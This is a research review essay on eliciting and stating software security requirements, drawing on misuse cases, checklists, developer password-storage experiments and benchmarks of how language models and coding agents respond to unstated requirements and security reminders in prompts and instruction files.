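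Finding more threats does not necessarily mean a better analysis. Some threats may be impossible. Mbaka and Tuma give the example of an outsider submitting malicious code to a GitHub repository, which seems plausible but is prevented by the repository's protection rules. Other threats are real but hardly matter. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied two small teams of experts, seven people in all, who analysed a system for updating the software in vehicles. One team considered the most important risks first and found twice as many high-priority threats. The other listed threats systematically, ranked them afterwards, and found more threats of medium and low priority.

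Identifying an important threat protects the product only if somebody then turns it into a requirement, chooses a defence, writes the code correctly and keeps it working through later changes. The shop's team could draw an excellent misuse case about the nosy customer and still forget the ownership check when it adds invoices. To find out whether misuse cases make software safer, researchers would need comparable teams to build the same shop, some with misuse cases and some without, and testers to try to open other people's orders. This would be expensive with human teams, which is perhaps why the studies don't go beyond the diagram.

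### What happens in the author's head

Sindre and Opdahl list several benefits of misuse cases. Customers may feel reassured when they see their worries in writing, and maintainers can look up why a defence exists, but both benefits require somebody to read the document. Sindre and Opdahl also expect analysts to think of attacks that are new to them while writing misuse cases, which does not require anybody else to read the document.

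Alexander (2003) suggests in *Misuse Cases* that it helps to present a threat as a person, because people evolved in groups and are good at judging what a hostile person might be planning. Alexander compares the process to chess, in which a player's best move depends on the opponent's best reply. For example, a driver locks the car, a thief breaks in and short-circuits the ignition, and the designer responds by adding a transmission lock or a digital code in the key. Each reply suggests a new requirement. Sometimes the name of a misuse case is enough to reveal a gap.

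Alexander also uses templates of standard headings, which remind an author to ask about each subject, much as a security checklist does. Judging from practice rather than measurement, he finds the templates useful but thinks inventing a hostile actor is sometimes more powerful.

The experiments mainly measured this part of the benefit, by counting the threats people thought of while drawing. They provide some evidence that people who try to think like attackers can produce long lists of threats, though a group that listed threats without a technique would have been a better baseline. They provide almost no evidence about how well a misuse case works as an instruction to a reader, because nobody had to build anything from the result. The little evidence on that question is mixed. Røstad considers the diagrams easy for customers to understand. Diallo and others, as summarised by Mbaka and Tuma,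 found that misuse cases were easier to learn than a formal security standard but produced output that was not easy to read.

A developer can therefore use misuse cases to write an instruction file without including them in it. Ten minutes spent imagining the nosy customer might lead the developer to write "Every order query filters by the logged-in customer", whether the file is for a colleague or a coding agent. Finding out whether an agent would do better with the misuse case itself requires experiments with models.

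The exercise should help most with requirements that the author knows but has not thought to mention. It can do less about attacks the author doesn't know, because somebody who has never heard of programs that copy network traffic is unlikely to write the basic path of "obtain password". Developers may avoid this problem by having a model write the misuse cases, since it can list attacks they have never heard of. But they would then be judging a finished list instead of working out the attacker's next move, and the model would have only the information they had given it about who in the warehouse should see what.

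## Checklists and templates: the method and its tests with people

A misuse case can contain only attacks that its author can imagine. A security checklist is a fixed list of questions or requirements that an author goes through for each system, and it adds the knowledge of the people who wrote it. The author doesn't have to remember that an intruder might switch off the log, only to recognise that an item about it applies. An expert may have written that item years ago and doesn't need to be present.

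### One sentence and six missing items

Wilander and Gustavsson illustrated this with the seven towns' one-sentence requirement on electronic signatures. They compared it with the ISO/IEC standard for managing security, which two of the buyers in their study already required. The standard has six points to consider:

- keeping the signing keys secret
- protecting the public key, which other people use to check a signature, from alteration
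- the quality of the signature algorithm
- the length of the keys
- using different keys for signing and for encryption
- making the signatures legally binding

An official with no training in cryptography would be unlikely to think of the fifth point, but could easily copy it into a tender.

Logging had gaps too. Seven of the eleven specifications covered it without citing a standard. They left out points such as preventing anyone from switching the log off, keeping the people who review the log separate from those whose actions it records, and handling full storage.

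With the list, the official may recognise that the key length must be specified but still be unable to choose the number of bits.

### Templates that start from a function

With an ordinary checklist, the author has to work out where in the system each item applies. Riaz, King and colleagues, in *Identifying the Implied*, tested a process called Security Discoverer that does part of this work. It starts from functional requirements, which people usually do write down:

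1. A program reads each sentence and predicts which of six security goals it implies: confidentiality, integrity, availability, identification and authentication, accountability, or privacy.
2. The program suggests templates for those goals from a set of 19.
3. An analyst picks the templates that apply and fills in who acts, what they do and what they do it to.

Take the shop's sentence "A customer can view past orders". The person acting is the customer, the action is "view", and the object is past orders, which include addresses. Riaz and colleagues' own example, viewing a patient's discharge instructions, implies confidentiality and accountability, and the shop's sentence is similar. Filled in for the shop, their accountability template produces two requirements:

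- The system shall log every time a customer views past orders.
- Each log entry shall include at least the customer's identity, the time, the action, the order and the identity of the order's owner.

A linked template adds that no user may modify the log.

The last detail in the log entry is the most useful one for the shop. The template's separate places for the viewer and the owner give the analyst a reason to consider that they could be different people, as when customer 17 opens customer 18's order. The log would only record that access, so the analyst also needs the confidentiality template on authorised access. A careful analyst might use it to write that only the customer who placed an order and the staff who ship it may view it, but a careless one might write "only authorised customers may view past orders", which a page that checks only the login could arguably satisfy.

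The 19 templates come from about 11,000 sentences in six healthcare documents. Riaz's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Inferring Security Requirements from Natural Language Requirements Artifacts*, reports that 13% of those sentences stated a security requirement and another 33% implied one. The program found 79% of the implied goals in these documents, and 82% of its predictions were correct. The medical origin matters because a hospital has good reason to log every time someone views a patient's record, but a shop may not want a log entry each time customers check their own orders.

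### Four experiments with 205 students

Riaz, Slankas and colleagues ran the first experiment at North Carolina State University and reported it in *Using templates to elicit implied security requirements from functional requirements* (2014). Three more followed, at the University of Trento, at North Carolina State again and at the University of Costa Rica. Each student received a short description of one function, such as documenting a visit to the doctor or making a payment by phone, and had to write the security requirements it implied. The researchers randomly chose which students saw suggested templates beside each sentence of the description.

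All the students, including those without templates, had four pages of reference material with 40 example requirements, grouped by security goal. The experiments therefore compare suggestions tied to particular sentences with a general list that students had to apply themselves.

Riaz and colleagues measured coverage as the share of an answer key that a student found, and relevance as the share of the student's own requirements that belonged in the key. Two researchers also rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Across all four experiments, students with templates had a coverage of 46%, against 25% for the others. Their relevance was 89% against 62%, and their quality 3.2 against 2.3. The separate results are less even:

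| Experiment | Students | Gain in coverage | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2013 | 50 | 27 points* | −0.03 |
| Trento, 2014 | 32 | 11 points | 0.44 |
| North Carolina, 2014 | 107 | 20 points* | 1.38* |
| Costa Rica, 2015 | 16 | 27 points* | 0.58 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The gain in coverage looks reliable, since it appeared in all four experiments and in two fields, healthcare and mobile banking. Evidence for the gain in quality depends heavily on one large experiment.

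However, the answer key favoured the templates, because the five researchers who wrote it used the same templates and followed much the same steps as the process under test. They partly made up for this by marking the other group generously. For example, a student who wrote that all data should be encrypted in transit got credit for every matching item in the key. No student wrote a relevant requirement that was missing from the key, perhaps because the key was complete, or because both groups saw examples from the same templates.

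The templates greatly reduced omissions, but even with suggestions beside each sentence, students missed more than half of the answer key.

### Having the list is not enough

Villamizar and colleagues' technique for checking user stories also narrows a list of security requirements to those relevant to the function under review. The list has 15 requirements based on guidance from OWASP, a community that publishes free material on web security. A program looks up the user story's verbs and nouns in a table of keywords. For example, "export" is linked to confidentiality, which has five requirements, and "modify" to integrity, which has three. The reviewer gets a form with only the matching requirements and compares them with what the team has written. If no keyword matches, the form contains the whole list.

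In the worked example, a customer wants to export personal information, and the team has written five security specifications for this story. The form shows the five confidentiality requirements. The specifications don't mention a separate session for each person or TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, so the reviewer marks two omissions.

Villamizar and colleagues tested the technique in three trials with 56 students, who had up to an hour to find 14 planted defects in the specifications for two user stories. Four of the defects were omissions, and the rest were ambiguities, contradictions and errors. In the first two trials, the comparison group had the full OWASP list and a list of defect types. Students using the technique found 54% and 69% of the defects, while those with only the lists found 23% both times.

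In the third trial, the comparison group also used an older method in which the reviewer invents attacks on the system, much as the author of a misuse case does. This group found 38% of the defects, while the group using the technique found 58%. Taking the attacker's viewpoint seems to have helped, but less than using a form that led reviewers through the relevant items.

The difference was largest for omissions. Villamizar and colleagues report that students using the technique found 92.4% of them, while students with only the list found 23.2%. The individual scores in the same paper average about 87% for the technique, and its overall results in the first two trials are also somewhat lower when calculated from those scores, but the gap remains wide. Of the 13 students with only the list whose results counted, seven found no omissions.

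The list has only 15 items, so its length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The form gave reviewers a box for each requirement, which made it harder to skip one. The trials cannot separate the effect of this form from the effect of having fewer items to read. They also measured only whether students noticed that the specifications lacked something on the OWASP list, the task a checklist suits best.

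### Catalogues helped the experts most

If a checklist can stand in for an absent expert, it should help novices most. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, tested this with catalogues, which are long lists of threats and the controls that counter them. Participants assessed the security of a planned airport control tower whose staff would work elsewhere and watch the runway through cameras. One catalogue, written for air traffic, had 32 threats and 51 controls. The other was a general German catalogue with 621 threats and 1,444 controls.

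In the second of two experiments, 15 professionals from Italian air-traffic companies worked alone, with one of the catalogues or with none. Two outside security experts rated their threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent):

| Participants | Number | Threats | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security expertise, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Security expertise, no catalogue | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
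| Security expertise, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Labunets concludes that non-experts with a catalogue can produce work comparable in quality to that of experts without one. The two groups' averages are close, but a statistical test did not confirm that they are equivalent. Every non-expert had a catalogue, so the experiment cannot measure how much the catalogues helped them. The clearest result is that security experts did much better with a catalogue than without one, although this comes from only nine people.

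The interviews suggest a reason. One expert advised starting from experience and then using the catalogue for general points that "could be forgotten". Novices started from the catalogue and could not easily judge the quality of what they found there. A checklist, like a misuse case, may therefore be more useful for reminding people of what they already know than for teaching them something new.

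### Ticked boxes and empty blanks

People often complain that checklist users tick the boxes without thinking, and the template experiments provide some evidence of this. In the first two experiments, only 62% and 59% of the students with templates filled in the blanks, and the rest left the wording general. Riaz and colleagues warn that students who accept suggestions without thinking could also inflate the coverage scores.

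For the next two experiments, the researchers marked the actor, action and object in each sentence, and the shares rose to 78% and 100%. Those students' grades also depended on quality, so the researchers ran a further test in Trento without that incentive. There, 15 of 18 students filled in the blanks, which suggests that the form's poor design probably caused much of what looked like laziness.

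The researchers also planted irrelevant suggestions in the second North Carolina experiment and in Costa Rica. Students with templates still scored 91% and 71% for relevance, respectively, so they were not accepting every suggestion.

When an author treats a template as a box-ticking exercise, the resulting requirement can be too vague for the developer who receives it. A developer told to "log every time the user performs the action on the resource" has to guess which action and which resource. The experiments did not test what developers do with such a sentence.

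### What a general list leaves out

The evidence is mixed on whether general lists miss requirements particular to a business, partly because so much of security is common to many businesses. For the 2016 thesis, Riaz developed a larger set of 131 templates from US government security guidance and used it on a networking product whose maker had its own process for finding security requirements. The templates led to equivalents of 105 of the company's 108 requirements. Two of the others concerned training, and the third, which the templates partly covered, concerned a specific operating system. However, this shows only that two systematic processes largely agree, and both could miss a rule that only a customer knows.

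Labunets's first experiment also found no clear advantage in using a specialised catalogue. Eighteen students with almost no knowledge of air traffic worked in pairs on the same control tower. Pairs with the air-traffic catalogue scored 3.3 for both threats and controls, while pairs with the general one scored 3.1 for threats and 3.6 for controls. The students still considered the specialised catalogue more useful.

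All 15 professionals in the experiment worked in the air traffic industry, and some had a catalogue written for it. One rater praised a participant as the only one to name a threat relating to air traffic itself, the loss of safe distance between aircraft. Catalogues cannot be the only reason the others missed this threat, because at least four of the five people without a catalogue missed it too. When asked about security, people seem to think first of general security threats, even in a field they know well.

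The OWASP list includes a requirement that users have well-defined roles and privileges. In the shop example, this could prompt the owner to define a role for the warehouse staff, but the list doesn't contain the rule about what those staff may see. The owner has to write that rule rather than leave it to the reader.

### Long lists

A long list causes different problems for the author who consults it and the reader who receives the result. The general catalogue in Labunets's experiments runs to about 2,500 pages. One participant watched colleagues "getting lost in the pages" and always finding the same two or three items. The students who used it still did about as well as those with the 155-page air-traffic catalogue, but they had an index and two days for the task, which is more time than a developer is likely to spend writing an instruction file.

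Authors also need a way to work through the list. Labunets cites an earlier study in which a catalogue of non-functional requirements gave significantly better results only when combined with a systematic method. Security Discoverer and the technique by Villamizar and colleagues both provide such a method. They start from one function and show only the items that seem to apply. Even so, one student who used Villamizar and colleagues' technique found that the review "may be exhausting and time-consuming".

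Choosing items by function makes the author's work easier but does not necessarily produce a short document. In the template experiments, the answer key for one description of a doctor's visit contained 110 requirements. An author who found them all would write far more text for that one function than a typical instruction file contains. Whether a developer would read to the end is unknown, and the drawbacks of long lists for models are a separate question.

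Some of that length is avoidable, because many of the 110 requirements repeat one rule for different pieces of data. The researchers accepted "encrypt all data in transit" as covering several of them at once. The shop's developer could go through a long checklist in the same way and write one line requiring an ownership check on every request for order data, instead of separate lines for invoices, exports and refunds.

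## What happens to a security requirement that nobody states

A developer who has worked through a checklist will still leave some security requirements out of an instruction file, because the file should be short and no checklist covers everything about the shop. How much harm this does depends on the builder, who may meet a requirement without being told to.

### Three of the Swedish systems

The eleven Swedish specifications showed what the buyers had left out, but not how the suppliers dealt with the gaps. Wilander and Gustavsson (2007), in *The Impact of Neglecting Domain-Specific Security and Privacy Requirements*, therefore interviewed the buyers' project leaders for three of the systems, for one to two hours each. The health care system was a standard product that the supplier configured. The road toll system combined standard components with new code, and the medical advice system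 was built from scratch. The suppliers were IBM, Cap Gemini and the Swedish company WM-data, though the paper doesn't specify which supplier built which system.

The suppliers made up for poor requirements in their own field, software engineering, but not for missing security and privacy requirements that were specific to the customer's field. As a result, all three systems had security flaws, privacy flaws or both. A supplier like these might have protected the shop's passwords without being asked, but would have had no way of knowing that warehouse staff shouldn't see payment details.

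Wilander and Gustavsson chose these three systems partly because they had some of the best security requirements of the eleven, and they expected the other eight to do no better.

The favorable findings about the suppliers are less certain than the unfavorable ones, because the suppliers' customers reported them. A project leader in health care is likely to notice when the wrong staff can open a patient's record, but much less likely to notice that the supplier forgot to validate input. So the interviews may overstate how well the suppliers handled general requirements.

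### Developers without a security instruction

Password storage is a good test of whether builders meet general requirements without being asked, because it hardly depends on the customer's business. A program should store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Before hashing, it should add a salt, a random value for each account, so a thief cannot look the hashes up in a ready-made table. It should also repeat the calculation many times to slow down password guessing.

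Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to program user registration for a social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, and did not mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made functions for storing passwords, and the other half used JSF, which has none.

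The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 and counted 6 or more as secure, because a 6 matched industry best practice. All ten students without the instruction stored the passwords in plain text and scored 0. Of the ten with it, four scored 6, three used a hash with weaker settings, and three scored 0.

Knowledge of security made little difference. The researchers scored the students from 4 to 28 by adding up their ratings of their own expertise. One of the two students with the highest score, 23, did not get the instruction and stored the passwords in plain text, although Spring had the functions needed to store them securely. The student with the lowest score, 8, got the instruction and stored the passwords securely, though the registration didn't work.

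An earlier trial run suggests that some students knew how to store passwords securely but did not think to do it. After finishing the task, the students filled in a questionnaire that asked about secure password storage. Some of those without the instruction read the questions, went back to their code and added the protection.

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, 18 of whom were from the first study. This time, any solution with a hash counted as secure. Of the 20 students given the instruction, 12 met this standard. None of the 20 without it met even this standard, though records of their code showed that two had tried and given up.

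Of the 20 students without the instruction, eight said they had not known that hashing and salting mattered. Three considered functionality more important, two said that security was not part of the task, and three knew it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Two thought their storage was secure although they had done nothing to protect it, and the remaining two had tried to secure theirs. By their own account, fewer than half left the protection out because they didn't know about it. The researchers caution that students may have claimed knowledge out of embarrassment, or claimed ignorance to avoid explaining themselves.

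### Freelancers and company developers

Many students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired freelancers to finish a photo-sharing site. The main comparison includes 42 freelancers and excludes one who suspected a study. Four of the 21 freelancers given no security instruction hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 13 of the 21 who were given one.

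Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was research and got nearly the same result. Hiding the purpose of the study therefore seems to have made little difference.

| Participants | Secure without the instruction | Secure with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Students, 2018 (includes 18 from 2017) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
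| Freelancers, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, 2020 | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The table uses the looser standard, under which any hash counts, so the 2017 figure is seven rather than four. This standard makes some freelancers' work look more secure than it was. Of the 13 who had the instruction and passed in 2019, five used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. Only five scored 6. Other freelancers used Base64, which just rewrites text in a different set of characters and can be reversed by anyone. An instruction to "store passwords securely" makes people try, but it doesn't specify a method.

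Ten freelancers said the client should have included security in the task description. One had looked for password encryption in the requirements and asked where it was. When a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the researchers usually used the chat to ask for secure storage, as a client with little technical knowledge might. Twelve of the 18 who received this request then added a hash. The extra work took a median of about three hours, though one freelancer needed only ten minutes.

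The freelancers' results may slightly exaggerate the effect of the instruction. Of the freelancers offered 100 euros, 11 of 31 accepted when the offer mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. Those who felt unsure about security may have declined the offer that mentioned it, leaving a more capable group. The student experiments avoid this problem because the students signed up before they learned which task they would get.

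*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) adds a group of 36 company developers. They submitted more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either students or freelancers, but those given the security instruction still did significantly better than those without it.

In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers asked to write a specification first stored passwords only slightly more securely than the others. Only 38% of developers remembered to hash the passwords, and 14% to salt them. Someone starting with a blank specification, or a blank instruction file, gets no reminder of any particular requirement.

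The Swedish project leaders said that suppliers took care of general requirements, which fits poorly with the password experiments. This may be partly because large suppliers have experienced staff and reviewers, while a student or freelancer works alone. Or the Swedish suppliers may have left out general protections without their customers noticing. Either way, it isn't safe to leave a general requirement unstated merely because any competent developer should know it.

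The group without the instruction may better represent ordinary work. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, a later summary of their research, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) say that clients without a technical background mostly ask for functionality and rarely for security.

### Sixty requirements for language models

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied what language models do when a prompt omits a requirement. The tasks were explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and each had 20 requirements. For travel advice, these included a friendly tone, a mention of visa rules and a warning about weather that could disrupt the trip. Of the 60 requirements, 21 came from three published prompts. A language model proposed the others by brainstorming or by looking for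 faults in earlier answers, and people picked out the important ones.

Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten. The researchers varied the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often. A script or a second language model then checked the answers against all 20. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the model's judgments agreed with theirs 95.6% of the time.

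The main experiment covered GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 from Meta. Leaving a requirement out reduced the share of answers that met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. The share of such cases was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations.

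Even that low figure for conditional requirements may be too high, because the researchers instructed the checking model to count a requirement as met whenever it does not apply. An answer about a trip within the traveller's own country would therefore pass the visa requirement without mentioning visas.

A 98% success rate is reasonable for a friendly tone but too low for many security requirements. One order page without the ownership check is enough to expose every customer's address. If an agent writes 40 new order pages for the shop in a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of lacking the check, the probability that at least one page lacks it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

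### Model updates and longer prompts

The models were also less consistent about unstated requirements. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements were in the prompt, results varied more than twice as much for an unstated requirement as for a stated one. The agent at the shop could check ownership on every page it writes, then stop doing so after a developer adds a few unrelated lines to the instruction file.

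Replacing the model can have the same effect. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that is easy to skim than a version released about three months earlier.

Over several years, the shop's owner might learn that a developer always checks who owns an order, and could reasonably stop mentioning it. The owner can't rely on a model in the same way, because its habits can change overnight when its provider releases a new version.

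Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models meet each one less reliably when the prompt contains many. With a single requirement in the prompt, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, GPT-4o met each requirement 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7% of the time. A few requirements, such as those on formatting, conflicted with one another, but many of those that the models met less often had no obvious conflict. Llama's success rate at mentioning whether transport was available fell by 63.9% when the prompt contained more requirements.

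If the shop's developer adds 18 sensible security lines to the file, the agent may follow the line about order ownership less reliably than if it were the only one. Adding a correct line can therefore make the product less secure.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, several generations ago, so the percentages probably do not hold for current ones. The strongest of the three, o3-mini, met the most unstated requirements (44.7%), and newer models may well meet more and may also handle long lists better. The findings more likely to hold are that unstated requirements are less stable and that conditional ones are harder to guess, but these also need testing on current models.

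None of the three tasks involves writing secure code. A model might guess that a product description should avoid odd characters and still write an order page that doesn't check who is requesting the order. The results also come from single answers, whereas a coding agent can read the repository and find an ownership check to copy. The closest equivalent to the password experiments for a coding agent would be to request a working feature without mentioning security and then attack the result. Experiments on security reminders need such runs for comparison.

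People and models also differ in whether they ask about unstated requirements. Five freelancers in the 2019 experiment asked which hash function to use. Another asked whether to store the passwords securely but, before the researchers could answer, submitted code that stored them in plain text. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models often failed to detect ambiguous requests, and a model that doesn't detect a gap is unlikely to ask about it.

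### A gap or an economy

When an instruction file has no security requirements, its author may have left a gap or may have omitted them to keep the file short. The password experiments support the first interpretation, and Naiakshina and colleagues conclude from the earliest of them that people who want security have to ask for it explicitly. The second is consistent with Yang and colleagues' suggestion to leave out requirements the model already meets, to keep the prompt focused on the rest, and with Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md short.

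The second reading has some experimental support. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that tries stating different selections of requirements in the prompt and keeps the selection that gives the best results across all the requirements, stated or not. On the three main tasks, it raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

They also tried this on a website-building task for a coding agent, starting from a prompt that developers had shared in the Cursor community. The program cut the prompt from 431 tokens (word fragments) to 121, and accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.4%. A second program, which reworded the requirements and could also reorganise them, produced a 654-token prompt that reached 53.5%.

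Both programs test many prompts and measure the results, which people who write instruction files usually don't do. Without such tests, it is hard to know what a model will do by default, and developers don't seem to guess well. In the main experiment, 21 of the 60 requirements came from published prompts, and the models met 65.2% of those even when the prompt left them out, so the developers had mostly written down what the models would do anyway. They had seldom included conditional requirements, which models tend to miss. These made up only three of the 21, compared with 40% of all 60.

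Three prompts are a small sample, but they are evidence against the assumption that developers leave out the right things. If instruction files resemble these prompts, developers did not carefully decide which security requirements to leave out of them. The low share of files that mention security cannot settle this, because it doesn't show why developers left security out.

Leaving out a necessary security requirement can also do much more harm than including an unnecessary one. The omission can expose customer data, perhaps without anybody noticing, while an unnecessary line uses a little of the model's context and may slightly weaken the effect of the other lines. An author should therefore want much better evidence before leaving out a security requirement than before leaving out a formatting rule.

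### General and domain-specific requirements

The Swedish interviews suggest a compromise. Perhaps an author can safely leave out general requirements, such as those about password storage, because the builder already knows them, but should write down domain-specific ones, such as those about the warehouse.

The password experiments are strong evidence against the first half of this rule, at least for people. Secure password storage is a general requirement, yet none of the students and few of the freelancers stored passwords securely without being told to. A model may know more about password storage than most developers, but the developers in these experiments often knew about secure storage too and still left it out.

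The results from Yang and colleagues do not test the rule directly, because they separate requirements that always apply from conditional ones. This is a different distinction, as four possible requirements for the shop illustrate:

| | Always applies | Applies in some situations |
|---|---|---|
| General | Keep passwords and keys out of the code. | If customers can upload a file, check its type and size. |
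| Domain-specific | Keep customer data on servers in Europe. | When warehouse staff open an order, hide the payment details. |

The rest of this argument is inference, since neither the password experiments nor the study by Yang and colleagues compared requirements across all four cells. An agent seems most likely to meet the requirement about keys without being told and least likely to meet the one about the warehouse. The other two could each go wrong. An agent knows how to check an uploaded file but may not recognise that the situation calls for it. It cannot know that the data must stay in Europe unless somebody has written that down or the existing code makes it clear.

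If this is right, the two problems need different remedies. A small prompt may be enough when the builder has the knowledge but doesn't apply it. For example, a few questions about password storage led some of the Bonn students to go back to their code. But a general reminder can't supply information the builder lacks, so somebody who knows the business has to state the rule.

The shop's ownership check falls between the two. A model could probably infer that one customer should not read another's orders, but not that the shop, say, sells to companies and lets colleagues see each other's purchases. An agent that applied the usual rule would then block legitimate users, and a developer who noticed might remove the check altogether.

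An agent may also pick up a domain-specific requirement from existing code, even if the instruction file doesn't mention it. The agent is most likely to miss the requirement when a developer asks for something new, such as the shop's first nightly export, because there is no similar code to copy.

The distinction between general and domain-specific requirements helps a developer decide what to write down first, but it doesn't show whether a particular requirement can safely go unstated. Testing the product is a more direct way to find out. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements, checking all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes, and stating only those the model needs. For the shop, a test could log in as customer 17 and try to open customer 18's order. If that test keeps passing after every change, the developer has a good reason to leave the ownership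 rule out of the instruction file.

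## What happens when a coding model is told about security

Logging in as customer 17 and trying customer 18's order number tests one rule in one shop. Researchers run similar tests on a larger scale with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests. They give a model the same task with different security text, run ordinary tests to see whether the code works, and then attack the code.

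### Three kinds of reminder

A security reminder is text in a model's prompt that asks for secure code. Researchers usually compare no reminder, a general one, and one that names the weaknesses the tests will check for. The names often come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of ways software can be insecure.

BaxBench, one of the simpler benchmarks of this kind, has 28 scenarios in which the model writes the server side of a small web application from a description of its functions. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, quotes its published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of applications that both worked and withstood the attacks was 56.1% without a security reminder and 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses.

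Reminders have done much less in large existing projects. Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues (2025), in *SecRepoBench*, built 318 tasks from real security fixes in 27 C and C++ projects. They removed the code around each fix and had a model fill the gap from a description that didn't mention security. They tried three reminders, each more specific than the one before, on ten models, and repeated the test on SecCodePLT, an older benchmark of self-contained programs. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that worked and were secure:

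| Reminder | Self-contained programs | Real projects |
|---|---|---|
| General | +4.9 | +0.4 |
| More specific | +4.4 | −0.3 |
| With a stronger hint on how to write the code securely | +19.0 | +1.6 |

A gain of 1.6 points is about five tasks out of 318. The benchmark may have hidden the effect of a reminder because it was too hard for these models, which date from 2024. Even for the best model in the study, which was slightly newer, most of the incorrect answers did not compile, which no security text could have fixed. But even with a general reminder, that model also wrote 41 answers that worked and were insecure. The most common fault, found in 12 of them, was a missing check, as when the shop's order page doesn't verify who owns the order.

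In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could explore a project and run its code. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from Python projects. In each, the agent has to write a feature that a human programmer once wrote with a security flaw that was later repaired. One such feature is the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. An agent's version worked, but it returned early in some cases, so an attacker could work out which user names existed by timing the replies.

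The main experiment included a general reminder throughout, so it cannot show what that reminder achieved. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger ones on Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Security text | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

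Naming the weakness in the prompt raised the number of secure solutions from 22 to 28. Even then, another 75 solutions worked but failed the security tests. The agent apparently had the relevant security knowledge but either could not apply it to this code or neglected it while getting the feature to work.

The stronger reminders also made some secure solutions stop working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may concentrate on security and overlook ordinary requirements. In their introduction, they report a 7-point drop in working solutions for both reminders, but in their table the drop was 7 points when the agent picked the weakness and only 1.6 when the reminder named it.

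### Results for models from 2026

The security company Endor Labs runs newer models on the SusVibes tasks and tells them only to follow security best practices. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 37.4%. The previous version, Fable 5.0, scored 60.3% and 19.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked just behind Fable 5.1, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

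These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose tests require details nobody could reasonably guess, and it gives no credit when it finds that the model recalled the historical fix. Counting the recalled fixes would raise Fable 5.1's secure share to 41.3%. Still, a better model with a general reminder gained far more than Claude 4 Sonnet did from being told the exact weakness.

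About 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure. Haynes estimates that a verified secure solution costs about $10 and that reviewing the whole batch costs roughly $7,800, because a reviewer has to read every solution to find the secure ones.

A general reminder about security can help current models a good deal. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that studied Cursor's rule files) gave agents 96 tasks similar to BaxBench's and added one sentence to the prompt: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." This substantially improved security for all three models tested (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3) when the agents wrote an application from scratch.

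That result suggests that even a vague security line can be useful. It seems to make a model use knowledge it already has, as the questionnaire did for some of the Bonn students. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, lists "Follow best practices" among the lines to leave out, because it doesn't tell an agent what the repository requires. That is true, and a vague security line won't convey the shop's rule about the warehouse.

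### The named weakness as a perfect misuse analysis

BaxBench includes a security reminder that names specific weaknesses. The paper calls this reminder unrealistic, since whoever writes it must foresee every weakness the tests will check, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

The benchmark's reminder is based on the tests and lists only the misuses that the next feature is likely to permit. Someone writing misuse cases tries to identify the same misuses without seeing the tests, and the resulting list is usually too long in some places and too short in others. The students who analysed a web shop came up with 48 different misuses between them, and a developer with that list would not know which two or three applied to the next feature.

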